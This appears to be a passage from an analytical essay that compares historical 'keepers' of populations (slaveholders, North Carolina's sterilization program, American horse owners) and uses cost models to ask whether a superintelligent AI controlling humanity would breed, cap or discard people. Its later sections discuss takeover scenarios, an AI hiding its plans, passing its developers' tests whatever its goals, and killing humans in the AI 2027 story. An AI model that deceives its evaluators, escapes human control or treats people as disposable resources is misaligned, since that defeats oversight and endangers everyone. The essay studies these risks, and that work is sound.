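A birth limit also becomes selective if a government enforces it more strictly on one group. In Xinjiang, home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, the authorities tightened birth limits from 2017, while the rest of China was loosening them. The region's official birth rate fell from 15.9 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. The Chinese government says it was applying the same limits to everyone and that development also lowered the rate. Its critics see an attempt to reduce the Uyghur population. In either case, the limits applied only to how many children a couple had, but they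 changed who made up the next generation.

### Two aims in one keeper

The four marks give mixed results in every case:

| Keeper | Barred people for their traits | Chose or judged fathers | Value of an ordinary extra child | What the keeper recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaveholders in the testimony | Rarely | Sometimes, for size and strength | Positive | Births and prices; almost nothing on matching |
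| Frederick William I, for his guards | No | Yes, for height | None | Soldiers' heights; no known breeding records |
| Romania, 1966–1989 | No | Only to permit abortion for hereditary disease | Positive | Births, pregnancies and abortions |
| China, 1980–2015 | Yes, under some laws | Yes, in examinations before marriage | Negative above the limit | Births per couple; some hereditary diseases |

None of these keepers fits one description completely, so the marks do not sort keepers into two kinds. They work better as measures of two preferences that a single keeper can hold at once. Let *a* be the value of one more average person to the keeper, after costs, and let *b* be how much more the keeper values a person who is one standard deviation above average in the desired trait. If a couple averages *m* standard deviations above the mean, and the heritability is *h*², their child is worth, on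 average,

*a* + *b* × *h*² × *m*

A keeper gains from preventing a birth only if the child's expected value to the keeper is negative. Suppose that *a* is 20, *b* is 10 and the heritability is 0.5. The expected value is then negative only if the parents average more than four standard deviations below the mean, which almost no parents do. If *a* is −5 instead, a keeper wants children only from parents who average at least one standard deviation above the mean. Both keepers value strength equally, but the first wants children from almost everyone and the second from a small minority.

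This simple model assumes that births are not scarce. If each mother can raise only a few children, or total numbers are capped, an ordinary child may take the place of a better one, and a keeper may exclude its parents even though *a* is positive. But the model explains how McClain could share the eugenicists' interest in the quality of children without sharing their wish to stop most of the people they looked down on from having children. It also explains why the most informative mark is the value of an ordinary child. A keeper's interest in fathers or in strength shows that *b* is above zero, but gives little information about *a*.

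The two aims are distinct, though few keepers held only one of them. In 2021 China reversed its policy on numbers, amending its family planning law to allow three children and encourage births, but it kept its commitment to raising the population's quality.

Breeding for numbers and breeding for traits are harder to separate when a keeper has the same motive for both. Wilkerson wanted many babies, and husky ones, because buyers paid for every child who grew up and paid more for the sturdy ones. If buyers had stopped paying extra for strength, he would have had little reason to care who the parents were. Galton, by contrast, wanted more people of high civic worth whether or not anyone would pay for them.

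## What makes a keeper change its aim

Jamaican planters began to reward births when abolitionists threatened the slave trade. They thought no better of the people they enslaved than before, but a child had become worth more to them because they could no longer count on buying replacements. This suggests the hypothesis that a keeper breeds for numbers as long as one more person is worth more to the keeper than that person costs, and turns to selection, a population ceiling or neglect once that is no longer true.

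In symbols, the value of one more person is

*V* = min(*w*, *s*) − *c*

Here *w* is what the person's work or company is worth to the keeper, *s* is the least the keeper would have to give up to get the same thing another way, and *c* is what the keeper gives up to keep the person, including whatever else it could have done with the same food, land and attention. Only the smaller of *w* and *s* counts, because a keeper who lost the person would find a substitute if *s* were smaller and go without if *w* were. When a slaveholder chooses between rearing and buying, the substitute is an adult for sale. If a new substitute lowers *s*, *V* can turn negative even while people work as well as they ever did.

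What the keeper does next depends on why *V* fell. If some people are still worth more to it than the resources they use, and it can tell in advance whose children they will be, it has a reason to select parents. If the first thousand people are worth having but the next thousand are not, capping the population makes more sense. A keeper that expects to gain nothing from anyone may stop putting resources into births and upkeep altogether.

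If "worth" covered anything a keeper might want, every policy would confirm the hypothesis. So we can test it only where we have evidence of value and cost apart from the births themselves, such as prices, feed bills or welfare budgets. Some evidence of this kind exists for two populations whose keepers once wanted more of them and later wanted far fewer.

### Black women in the South, before and after slavery

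The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts traced the first of these reversals in *Killing the Black Body* (1997). According to Penn Today's *Revisiting Killing the Black Body 20 years later*, she began her research after reading in the late 1980s about Black women jailed for using drugs while pregnant. She thought the prosecutors were punishing them for having babies. In her account, the more children an enslaved woman had, the more she was worth to her owner, so slaveholders developed laws and practices that forced women to have them. When slavery ended and nobody could seize the children for profit, governments began to treat Black women's childbearing as a danger to society.

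Hymson's *Literature Review* reports that a woman's expected fertility affected her price at auction, and that some owners protected the unborn child even while they beat its mother. A witness quoted in *Chains of Slavery* described white people digging a hole just big enough for a pregnant woman's stomach, making her lie face down over it and whipping her back. Roberts takes this as an early case of treating a pregnant woman and her fetus as opponents. The practice also shows that the owner put a value on the child before it was born.

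After slavery, Black women were pressured to have fewer children rather than more. Roberts explains in *Race, Reproduction, and Constitutional Law* that during the Depression, eugenicists and the birth control movement prepared the way for public clinics meant to reduce births among poor Black southerners. In the 1970s it emerged that government welfare programs had coerced thousands of Black women a year into sterilization. In Aiken County, South Carolina, the only obstetrician who accepted Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, required women on welfare to agree to be sterilized after giving birth. Many states later adopted "family caps", which deny mothers on welfare any additional benefit for a new child.

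The hypothesis explains part of this story well. Emancipation in 1865 did not make Black children less healthy or less able to work, but it ended the former owners' claim to the children's future earnings. The hypothesis does not explain why anyone would then want to prevent the births. That required someone with power over Black women's reproduction who expected to pay for their children, and governments came to expect this as they took on the support of the poor. The aim changed because private owners who collected a child's earnings were replaced, after more than sixty years, by states that counted the child as an expense, and not because any single keeper changed its mind.

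### Who North Carolina sterilized

North Carolina is the best state for studying the later period because its program grew while most states were winding theirs down. *Final Report to the Governor of the State of North Carolina* (2012), by the Governor's Task Force, counts 7,528 sterilizations between 1929 and 1974. Only 223 took place before July 1935, compared with 2,983 in the decade from July 1950. About 85 percent of the victims were female, and 2,990 were under 20. Non-white people, most of them Black, made up 40 percent of the victims but roughly a quarter of the state's population.

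North Carolina's eugenics program at first mainly sterilized people in state institutions. It later reached many people outside them because the state, unlike others, let local welfare officials petition the Eugenics Board to sterilize their clients. Between July 1958 and June 1968, the board authorized 2,163 sterilizations, 1,805 of them for people living outside institutions.

Price and Darity (2010), in *The Economics of Race and Eugenic Sterilization in North Carolina*, used the board's figures for those ten years to test whether the program singled out Black people. The economist Irving Fisher (no relation to the statistician R. A. Fisher) had justified sterilization on economic grounds. By Price and Darity's account, his reasoning implied that Black people in particular held back growth and should be bred out of existence. Across the state's 100 counties, they found that the Black share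 of the population significantly predicted the number of sterilizations, and that no other group's share did.

A follow-up analysis tested whether the counties were trying to get rid of people the labor market did not need. It predicted the size of each racial group in a county from the county's poverty rate, and counted everyone above that prediction as "surplus". It then used a count regression to estimate how the expected number of sterilizations changed with each group's surplus. A larger Black surplus went with more sterilizations in five of six versions of the test, and in four of six after the analysis added controls for income, poverty, population density and the number of people in state psychiatric and mental institutions. A larger white surplus went with more sterilizations in only two versions, and in neither after the controls were added. The follow-up concluded that the program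 aimed to breed out an unwanted Black population, and called this genocide.

The evidence for racial targeting is stronger than the evidence about surplus labor. The calculation does not measure jobs, wages or whether anyone was looking for work. Poverty rates predicted the size of the Black population very poorly, so a county with many Black residents would usually have a large "surplus" whatever its labor market. The result therefore mostly repeats the earlier finding that counties with more Black residents sterilized more people. The data are county totals, so they cannot show which residents were sterilized or why.

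With the controls added, the link with the Black surplus disappeared for people in institutions but remained for those outside, whom welfare officials could reach directly.

### Prejudice, budgets and discretion

Roberts herself emphasizes racial ideology as the explanation. In a conversation published by the African American Policy Forum, she said that slavery laid the foundation for later government control of reproduction, including eugenics. People came to see Black women as "dangerous reproducers", so it seemed natural for the state to regulate them. She called it ludicrous to think that women had children to get a welfare check, because the check was too small to support a child. On this view, officials were acting on a myth about costs that racism had made believable, rather than weighing real costs.

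But slaveholders also thought Black people inferior, and they wanted more Black children. Racism accompanied both policies, so it cannot by itself explain why one replaced the other. A shift in who profited and who paid better explains the direction of the change, while racism helps explain whose children officials regarded as a burden.

Officials did talk about saving money, and James Heinrich, an obstetrician in California's prisons, was still doing so in the twenty-first century, according to *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation*. At least 144 women in those prisons had their tubes tied without proper consent between 2005 and 2012. When a reporter asked about the $147,460 the state had spent on sterilizations, Heinrich called it little "compared to what you save in welfare paying for these unwanted children". He mentioned neither heredity nor race there, and his reasoning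 could apply to any poor woman. Most of the people sterilized over the life of North Carolina's program were white. *Women and the Politics of Sterilization* (Schoen, 2012) describes the program as taking reproductive choices away from women who were poor, uneducated, African American or "promiscuous".

Local officials also had a great deal of freedom. Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, accounted for 267 of the 2,163 sterilizations in the ten years that Price and Darity studied. Guilford County, with a similar population, had 75. Mecklenburg's welfare office was probably keener on sterilization, since a poor child is unlikely to have cost Mecklenburg more than three times as much as one cost Guilford.

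A budget may have made the state willing to sterilize people, but individual officials decided that poverty and poor hygiene were good enough reasons. In 1968, the Eugenics Board declared Elaine Riddick, one of the first victims to speak publicly, unfit to be a parent because she was poor and had poor hygiene (WFAE, 2012). The doctor who delivered her baby sterilized her, and she didn't find out until she was 19, newly married and hoping to get pregnant again. She sued for a million dollars and lost. Janice Black was 14 when social workers labeled her "feeble-minded" and recommended sterilization.

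The timing is also inconclusive. Sterilizations peaked in the 1950s, when machines were replacing farm labor across the South, as the surplus-labor explanation would predict. But the task force also credits the Human Betterment League, a private group in Winston-Salem, with increasing public and financial support for eugenics in the state. The history of sterilization in the South fits the hypothesis, but too many things changed at once for it to be a strong test.

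### The American horse

Horses are a simpler case because farmers did not have to defend a theory that horses were inferior or persuade welfare officials. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives the number of horses and mules in the United States up to 1960, when the Department of Agriculture's counts became unreliable because they left out animals kept for recreation. For 2003 she prefers an estimate by the American Horse Council, an industry lobby. American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* gives the two latest figures. The figures from 2003 on cover only horses.

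| Year | Millions of animals |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 9.2 |
| 2017 | 7.2 |
| 2023 | 6.6 |

The population fell by 88 percent between 1915 and 1960. Part of the later recovery probably comes from better counting of pleasure horses, and other surveys from around 2002 found only 3.75 million and 5.1 million. Still, Kilby thinks it fairly safe to say that numbers reached their low point in the 1950s and then rose for decades.

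A horse in 1950 could pull a plow as well as a horse in 1915, but a tractor could now do the work for less. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in the South which found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs. Suppose a job cost 10 dollars an acre with mules and 5 with a tractor. The mules saved their owner the 5 dollars he would have spent on a tractor but cost him 10, so in the formula, *s* had dropped below *c*. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them for fewer than ten days a year but had to feed them every day.

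Regional differences support the same explanation. Labor was cheap in the Southeast, and a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford a tractor. Farmers there had less to gain by switching, and they kept their animals longer. Two southern regions' share of the country's horses and mules rose from 17 percent in 1920 to more than 38 percent in 1958.

Owners could sell a horse for meat when they no longer needed it. In 1940, slaughter for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equaled only 6 percent of that year's fall in the number of animals, so owners were probably letting old animals die without breeding replacements. From 1948 to 1958, slaughter averaged about 40 percent of the annual fall.

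Most of the remaining horses have been bred for other purposes. USEF's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever* divides the 9.2 million horses of 2003 into 3.9 million for recreation, 2.7 million for showing, 0.8 million for racing and 1.8 million for everything else, including work. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* contrasts the decline of the donkey and the mule with the breeding of Thoroughbreds for the track, and describes the growth of the American Quarter Horse, a favorite for recreational riding, to 2.6 million by 2010. A keeper who wants a horse for racing or for a child to ride cares much more about its parents than did a farmer who wanted something to pull a mower. So when breeding for numbers stopped paying, owners did turn to selection, as the hypothesis predicts. Fashion and taste now set much of a horse's value, but people still pay for it.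 The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* reports that recreation, racing and competition each added about 14 to 17 billion dollars in direct value in 2023, or had a total impact of over 36 billion dollars.

Wild horses in the United States are kept under a ceiling. Until the 1960s anyone could catch them for pet food or shoot them to save grass for cattle. Congress protected them in 1971, and federal land managers now hold each herd to a limit based on the resources of its range. In 2006 the limits totaled 28,000 horses and burros in the western states, about 4,000 fewer than the number living there. Herds can double in five years, so managers remove some animals and give others contraceptives. On the Maryland part of Assateague Island, the National Park Service uses contraceptive injections to keep the herd at 150 adults.

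Americans liked wild horses enough to protect them, but they didn't adopt all the surplus. In 2006, about 26,000 were living in government holding facilities, at a cost of around $770 each per year. Unadoptable horses were guaranteed lifetime care until December 2004, when Congress allowed unrestricted sales to save money.

### Useful or liked

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two MIRI researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, discuss horses in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that if the human population fell as far as the horse population did, it would be the worst event in human history. They also think the horses' decline could have been worse, because cars and tractors replaced their labor but not their company. If people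 could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate, even fewer real ones would have survived.

Their argument has three steps. Horses survived where they stayed useful or where someone loved them, so humans living with a superintelligence would need to be useful to it or have it care about them. Humans could not stay useful, because the AI could get more out of the same matter and energy by rearranging them. An AI developed in a competitive race would be unlikely to care about people even slightly.

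The history of the horse supports the first step fairly well, except that wild herds lived on western rangeland for centuries without serving anyone, and most of the people nearby had no affection for them. They survived because nobody wanted the land enough to clear it. A population can therefore last a long time if removing it isn't worth the trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence would find a use for everything, including the land. The history of the horse provides no evidence for or against that claim, which is about how far a superintelligence's technology and ambitions would reach.

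Horses also had millions of separate owners. A farmer who sold his team did not stop his neighbor from keeping a pony, so the species needed only a minority of people to like it in order to survive. A single AI in control of everything would have one set of preferences, and if it stopped wanting humans, no other keeper could take them in. If there were several AIs with different goals, humans would be in a position more like the horse's.

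### What an AI would share with earlier keepers

The cost comparison applies most easily to an AI. It requires only a keeper that has goals and limited resources and chooses means by how well they serve those goals, even if the keeper has no greed, cruelty or use for money. Farmers did not have to hate horses to replace them. An AI might not fit this description if it followed fixed rules regardless of the consequences or had no stable goals. But an AI capable of running a world with humans in it would probably be good at judging which means best served its goals, whatever they were.

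Prejudice is less certain to carry over to an AI. Officials who sterilized women for being poor or unmarried were often wrong about the heredity they claimed to be controlling, and a superintelligence should make fewer mistakes of that kind. Better judgment would have saved Carrie Buck from a false label, but it would not help someone whose upkeep really did exceed their value to the keeper. An AI also might not have the interest in domination that Roberts finds among slaveholders. *Chains of Slavery* describes how slaveholders used rape as a weapon of terror as well as a way to multiply their property. Without such motives, an AI might follow the comparison between upkeep and value more closely than any slaveholder did.

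Human keepers also depended on the people they controlled. A planter could not harvest a sugar crop alone, and that gave enslaved women some room to resist, as when they refused to wean early or fought to keep their exemptions from field work. Horses lost the protection of being needed when tractors replaced them. An AI might need people at first to build and repair its machines, but it would have a strong reason to end that dependence, because people could refuse to do the work.

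Moral protest has sometimes changed what keepers do. Abolitionists in Britain helped end the slave trade, and public affection for wild horses led to the 1971 law. But even with human keepers, protest has often come too late. North Carolina's legislature abolished the sterilization program in 1977, but the governor didn't apologize until 2002, after a newspaper series on it, and the state didn't repeal its last involuntary sterilization law until 2003. In 2012 the task force recommended paying each living victim 50,000 dollars, which Riddick thought was hardly enough. These protests worked through voters, legislators or people who cared about their reputation. An AI that needed no one's vote or good opinion would respond to a moral argument only if its goals already gave it some reason to.

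### Boudry's objection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the comparison rests on a mistaken assumption. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he argues that people expect AI to dominate them because natural selection made humans, like most animals, selfish and aggressive. Intelligence alone does not produce these drives. Two equally intelligent beings can have different goals, or none, and an AI that didn't evolve in a struggle for survival would have no inherited urge to subjugate anyone.

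Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between militaries already amounts to natural selection among AI systems, and will favor selfish ones. Boudry accepts that selection can act on software, but says animal domestication is a better comparison. Breeders made dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Likewise, developers and customers want AI systems that are helpful and harmless, and companies rush to correct the ones that aren't. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI is domesticated by his test, because humans decide which systems to build and release.

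In this picture, humans are the keepers, and they are breeding AI for traits. Boudry admits that domestication is never complete, since dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives. He wants developers to go further than any animal breeder has and produce AIs without any drive for self-preservation.

His objection is a good answer to the assumption that an AI must want to rule, but it doesn't address the cost comparison. Farmers didn't need to be hostile to horses to replace them with tractors. An AI with no desire to dominate could still find that people were using land or energy it needed for something else.

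The comparison with domestication also has a weakness, which Boudry's essay brings up by quoting Darwin's remark that human breeders can act "only on external and visible characters". AI developers, too, select mostly for behavior they can observe. The fox breeders in Novosibirsk could trust their test for tameness because a fox didn't know that its reaction to a person would decide whether it bred. A superintelligence would understand what its developers were testing for and could behave well during the tests whatever its goals were.

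In the summary of a talk with the same title, Boudry agrees with more pessimistic writers that AIs could become very dangerous if people let them "go feral" and evolve without human control. By his definition, this would begin when humans stopped deciding which systems get built. An AI that chose its own successors would no longer be domesticated, and if it also controlled the food, space and medicine that people depend on, it would be their keeper.

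## If the AI valued human labor

An AI in that position might still want people to work for it. The argument that it would breed them for numbers depends on four claims: that the AI needs work people can do; that people do it more cheaply than machines; that the AI will still need them in 15 to 20 years, when a child born now is old enough to work; and that making people have more children is a better way to get labor than the alternatives. If all four are true, the AI is in much the same position as Jefferson.

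Labor here means work the AI wants done, whoever does it. An AI that wanted humans in particular to do the work would value something about humans besides their output.

### What people can still do better

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), argues that people are so useful that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them. He imagines an AI of middling ability that plans to turn humanity into its minions. It would have them build power plants, make chips and memory, and dig up rare earth minerals, a job "too messy for robots". It would hide its plan and let them think it was serving them. Stock points out that people already do all of this, often working late into the night, and that they are cheap.

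Forecasts for the next few years partly support him. In each scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, workers move from cognitive occupations into other work. In the most extreme scenario, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower by 2030 than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they would have without it. An AI that can do its own thinking may still not have enough workers for physical tasks.

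Thinking is unlikely to be scarce for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. So an AI's main reason to keep human workers would be physical work.

Robots are improving fast but still fail at ordinary chores. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and factory tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, then made ten scored attempts in rooms it had not seen. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and fitted parts onto a moving cart without failing. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

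Results on physical robots are similar. The Chinese report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) describes a test on two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

Factory work suits robots better because it is repetitive. In November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. A humanoid running it picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them for production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, with 96 percent success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they took. In another test, the model swept rubbish into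 a dustpan 52 percent of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model had never succeeded at this task.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index. The best system's score rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. Playground still finds that robots are slow and that most real-robot tasks are unsolved. It projects that the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within a year if the recent pace holds, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each. A person paid $30 an hour who took six minutes would cost $3 per task. So Stock is right for now that people are cheap, at least for manual jobs that need a little judgment.

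### Useful, but not worth feeding

Even if robots outdid people at everything, people might still be worth employing because of *comparative advantage*, an idea associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Comparative advantage depends on how much of one product a worker gives up to make another. Suppose a robot can assemble 100 circuit boards or pack 20 crates in an hour, while a person can assemble one board or pack four crates. The robot is better at both, but it gives up five boards for each crate it packs, while the person gives up only a quarter of a board. If the person packs for an hour, the robot can spend 12 more minutes assembling boards and make 20 more of them. It therefore makes sense for the robot to specialize in boards and to employ the person to pack crates.

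In this example, an hour of the person's work saves a fifth of an hour of the robot's. If a robot costs the AI $20 an hour to run, the person's work is worth $4 an hour, or $8,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. If the robot's cost falls to $5 an hour, the person's work is worth $2,000 a year. If food, shelter and care cost $5,000 a year, the AI gains by keeping the person in the first case and loses in the second, even though the person's comparative advantage in packing crates is the same in both.

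The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same limit in a general model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Once they do all the work that growth depends on, a person's wage cannot exceed

*A* × *CEU*

*A* is what one more unit of computing adds to output, and *CEU* is the amount of computing needed to do the most demanding work that person can do. Nobody would pay the person more than *A* × *CEU*, because a computer would be cheaper. This limit is *s* in the last section's formula, the cost of the keeper's best substitute.

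Restrepo also explains why people and computers would not simply divide the work between them, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest they would. The supply of computing would grow while the supply of people stayed the same, so any essential task that only people did would hold back the rest of the economy. The economy would have to automate it. Only work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, might be left entirely to people.

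Restrepo takes the number of people as given. An AI that kept humans could try to remove the shortage by breeding more workers. But the enslaved population of the United States, which had one of the highest birth rates ever measured, took about 29 years to double, while the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years.

Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This would not hold if production also needed something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Even then, Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy and people would own some of both. None of this would protect people who had a keeper, because they could not leave to form their own economy and would not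 own the land.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts scarcity at the center of the argument. In a standard model, output depends on labor *L*, physical capital *K* such as factories and railroads, and the level of technology *A* (a different quantity from Restrepo's). A worker's wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

*w* = *aAL*^(*a*−1)*K*^*b*

The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly output responds to labor and to capital. They add up to less than one if output also depends on a fixed resource such as land. For example, *a* could be 0.6 and *b* 0.3, and the workforce could grow 1,000-fold with the addition of AI workers who can do anything a person can. If capital stays the same, the wage falls by 94 percent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage still falls by half, because the amount of land has not grown.

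Better technology could make up for this, and Barnett expects that it may for many years. But technology cannot improve forever. Even at 1 percent a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers will mean lower wages. In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needs to live, because workers died and labor became scarce again. If AIs can replace those workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

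He was writing only about wages, and people could still live well on dividends, public support or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. But an AI that valued people only for their labor would have no reason to pay them a dividend.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI could put people's matter and energy to better use. The same argument applies to the resources needed to keep people alive, such as land. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops turn 0.5 percent of the sunlight on a field into food, and solar panels turn 20 percent of it into electricity, the land that feeds one person could instead supply a machine with roughly 4,000 watts. The AI loses by growing food there if a machine can do more with 4,000 watts than a person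 can with 100.

Stock would reply that land is not scarce for an AI. He thinks an AI would prefer the cold and vacuum of space, where there is far more energy, and that human demands are tiny by comparison. That may be true eventually, but an AI would need people's labor most while it was still on Earth building its first factories, which is also when it would have the least energy to spare.

### Two years of useful work

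A child born to be a worker is useful only if the AI still needs workers when the child grows up. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is the best-known account of how long that need might last. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI that its makers have failed to align is deployed to the public in 2028. The United States and China create special economic zones, where AI plans new factories and very high pay attracts large numbers of people who have lost their jobs. The AI's designs are generations ahead of anything these workers know, so it uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of construction.

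By the end of 2028 these factories are making a million robots a month. By late 2029 people realize they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy, but most people live on a generous basic income or pretend to do their old jobs. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are in its way and kills them, before a child conceived when the zones opened would have turned two.

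In this story, the AI badly needs labor and people are the cheapest source of it, but only for about two years. Its authors thought progress through 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than they described. If human labor also stayed useful for five times as long, that would be ten years, which is still too short to raise a worker.

How quickly robots can build more robots matters more than the exact dates. The story assumes that a robot economy without human help would double in size in about a year. Its reasoning is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that a superintelligence could design something better. Factories that depend on slow mining or scarce materials might take much longer to double.

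An AI that could not predict when robots would catch up would not know whether a child born now would still be needed as a worker in adulthood. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that machines will make human workers unnecessary, the chance that a newborn will still be needed at 18 is about 40 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, it is 15 percent.

### Rearing a worker or building one

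A slaveholder compared the cost of rearing a child with the price of buying an adult, but an AI would compare it with the cost of a robot that did the same work. Whether rearing a child was cheaper would depend on how slowly robotics advanced.

Suppose that a person costs the AI $5,000 a year to keep, from birth onward, and works from 18 to 57. Suppose also that every child survives, that the mother loses no working time and that training is free. These last three assumptions all favor rearing. Let *u* be the person's yearly upkeep, and let *T* be the number of years the AI's economy takes to double. The AI could put the child's upkeep into factories instead, and that investment would double every *T* years too. If the yearly cost of a robot doing the same work never changes, rearing pays only if that cost is more than

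*u* × [1 + (2^(18/*T*) − 1) / (1 − 2^(−40/*T*))]

The term 2^(18/*T*) is the factor by which an investment made at the child's birth would have grown by the time the child starts work. The last column of the table assumes robots get 10 percent cheaper every year instead of staying at a constant cost. The AI stops using the person once a robot costs less than the person's upkeep.

| Time for the AI's economy to double | Yearly robot cost above which rearing pays, if the cost stays constant | Robot cost needed today, if the cost falls 10% a year |
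|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.3 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 2 years | $2.6 million | $21 million |
| 5 years | $61,000 | $675,000 |
| 10 years | $18,000 | $266,000 |
| 20 years | $11,000 | $185,000 |

At the growth rate in *AI 2027*, raising a human worker would cost more than any plausible robot. A dollar invested instead of spent on a baby's food would grow to about $260,000 in eighteen years.

Playground's projection gives a rough idea of what robots might soon cost. If a person can do ten of its benchmark tasks an hour for 2,000 hours a year, robots would do the same work for $240,000 a year at $12 a task. If that cost never fell, rearing people would pay in an economy that doubled every five years, but not in one that doubled every two. If the cost fell by 10 percent a year, rearing would pay only in an economy growing about as slowly as today's, which doubles roughly every 20 years. Even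 at that rate, rearing would stop paying if the cost fell by more than about 11 percent a year.

Computing has been getting cheaper much faster than 11 percent a year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It measured this on mathematics, science and games of skill, and motors and metal will not get cheaper that fast. But much of the cost of a robot run by a leading language model is the model, so it would be surprising if the robot's cost fell by only 11 percent a year.

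Child labor would make rearing look somewhat better. Cato Carter carried thread as a small boy, and an AI without scruples might put children to work just as early. If children could do an adult's work from the age of ten, the break-even cost in an economy that doubles every five years would fall from $61,000 to $20,000. In an economy that doubles every year, it would still be about $5 million.

Rearing people for labor therefore makes sense mainly if an AI has taken control of humanity but cannot build a good robot hand for decades. This could happen if robots stopped improving while they still failed at one job in ten, if materials ran short, or if a war destroyed the factories that make chips. But an AI able to take over the world would probably also be good enough at engineering to solve such problems sooner.

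### Workers who are already here

Even an AI that needed people for decades might not need to force anyone to have children. More than eight billion people are already alive, and about 130 million more are born each year. Extra children would add nothing to the workforce for at least 15 years, and raising them would take some parents away from their work. An AI that needed workers soon would do better to move adults into the jobs it wanted done, as the AI in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story does with office workers who have lost their jobs. It could also cure the illnesses that make people stop working, since a 60-year-old who can work for another ten years is useful immediately.

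Such an AI could force adults to work without interfering in births, and it might not even need force. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine people coming to work for the money, and Stock expects an AI to convince them that serving it was their own idea. If the AI did want more children, it could pay for them, as Jamaica's legislature did. Forcing people to have children has a poor record by comparison. Mary Gaffney chewed cotton root to avoid pregnancy, and Romania's birth rate was back at its old level within 17 years of Decree 770.

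A superintelligence could probably enforce such a decree better than Ceaușescu did, since it could watch everyone all the time. Force would then take less effort, and an AI that didn't care about people's wishes would have little reason to avoid it. But children would still take just as long to grow up, even with better enforcement or artificial wombs.

An AI might rear people for one kind of labor long after robots had caught up. Stock mentions that people could serve as insurance against an unexpected crisis. For example, a fault that disabled every computer at once might leave no machine able to restart the others. The AI could not know when this would happen, so it would need trained adults at all times and have to keep replacing those who grew old.

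Suppose the AI wanted 100,000 technicians, each working from age 18 through 57. It would need 2,500 births a year, and the population would be 145,000 if it kept nobody alive past working age. At $5,000 each, their upkeep would come to $725 million a year, a trivial sum for an AI with the world's resources. Keeping them would make sense only if they did the job better than a sealed store of spare machines, which is doubtful, especially if the AI had raised them to be too obedient to improvise. If they did, the AI would value their labor but still cap the population, because each birth beyond the 2,500 it needed that year would only add to its expenses.

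## If the AI valued particular human properties

An AI that wanted work done would have no reason to prefer a person to a robot that did the job as cheaply. An AI that valued something about people themselves, such as their company or their praise, might keep people even if robots did every job better. But it would not value everyone equally, because some people have more of any given quality than others, so it would have a reason to care whose children were born, as Galton did.

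### What an AI might want in people

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists four things an AI might breed people for. The AI might want people to be compliant and predictable, as owners want dogs to be. It might want specialists with a gift for mathematics, spotting patterns or social harmony, much as some dogs have unusually good sight or smell. It might prefer people who feel little stress, fear or aggression. Or it might want bodies that resist disease or use fewer resources.

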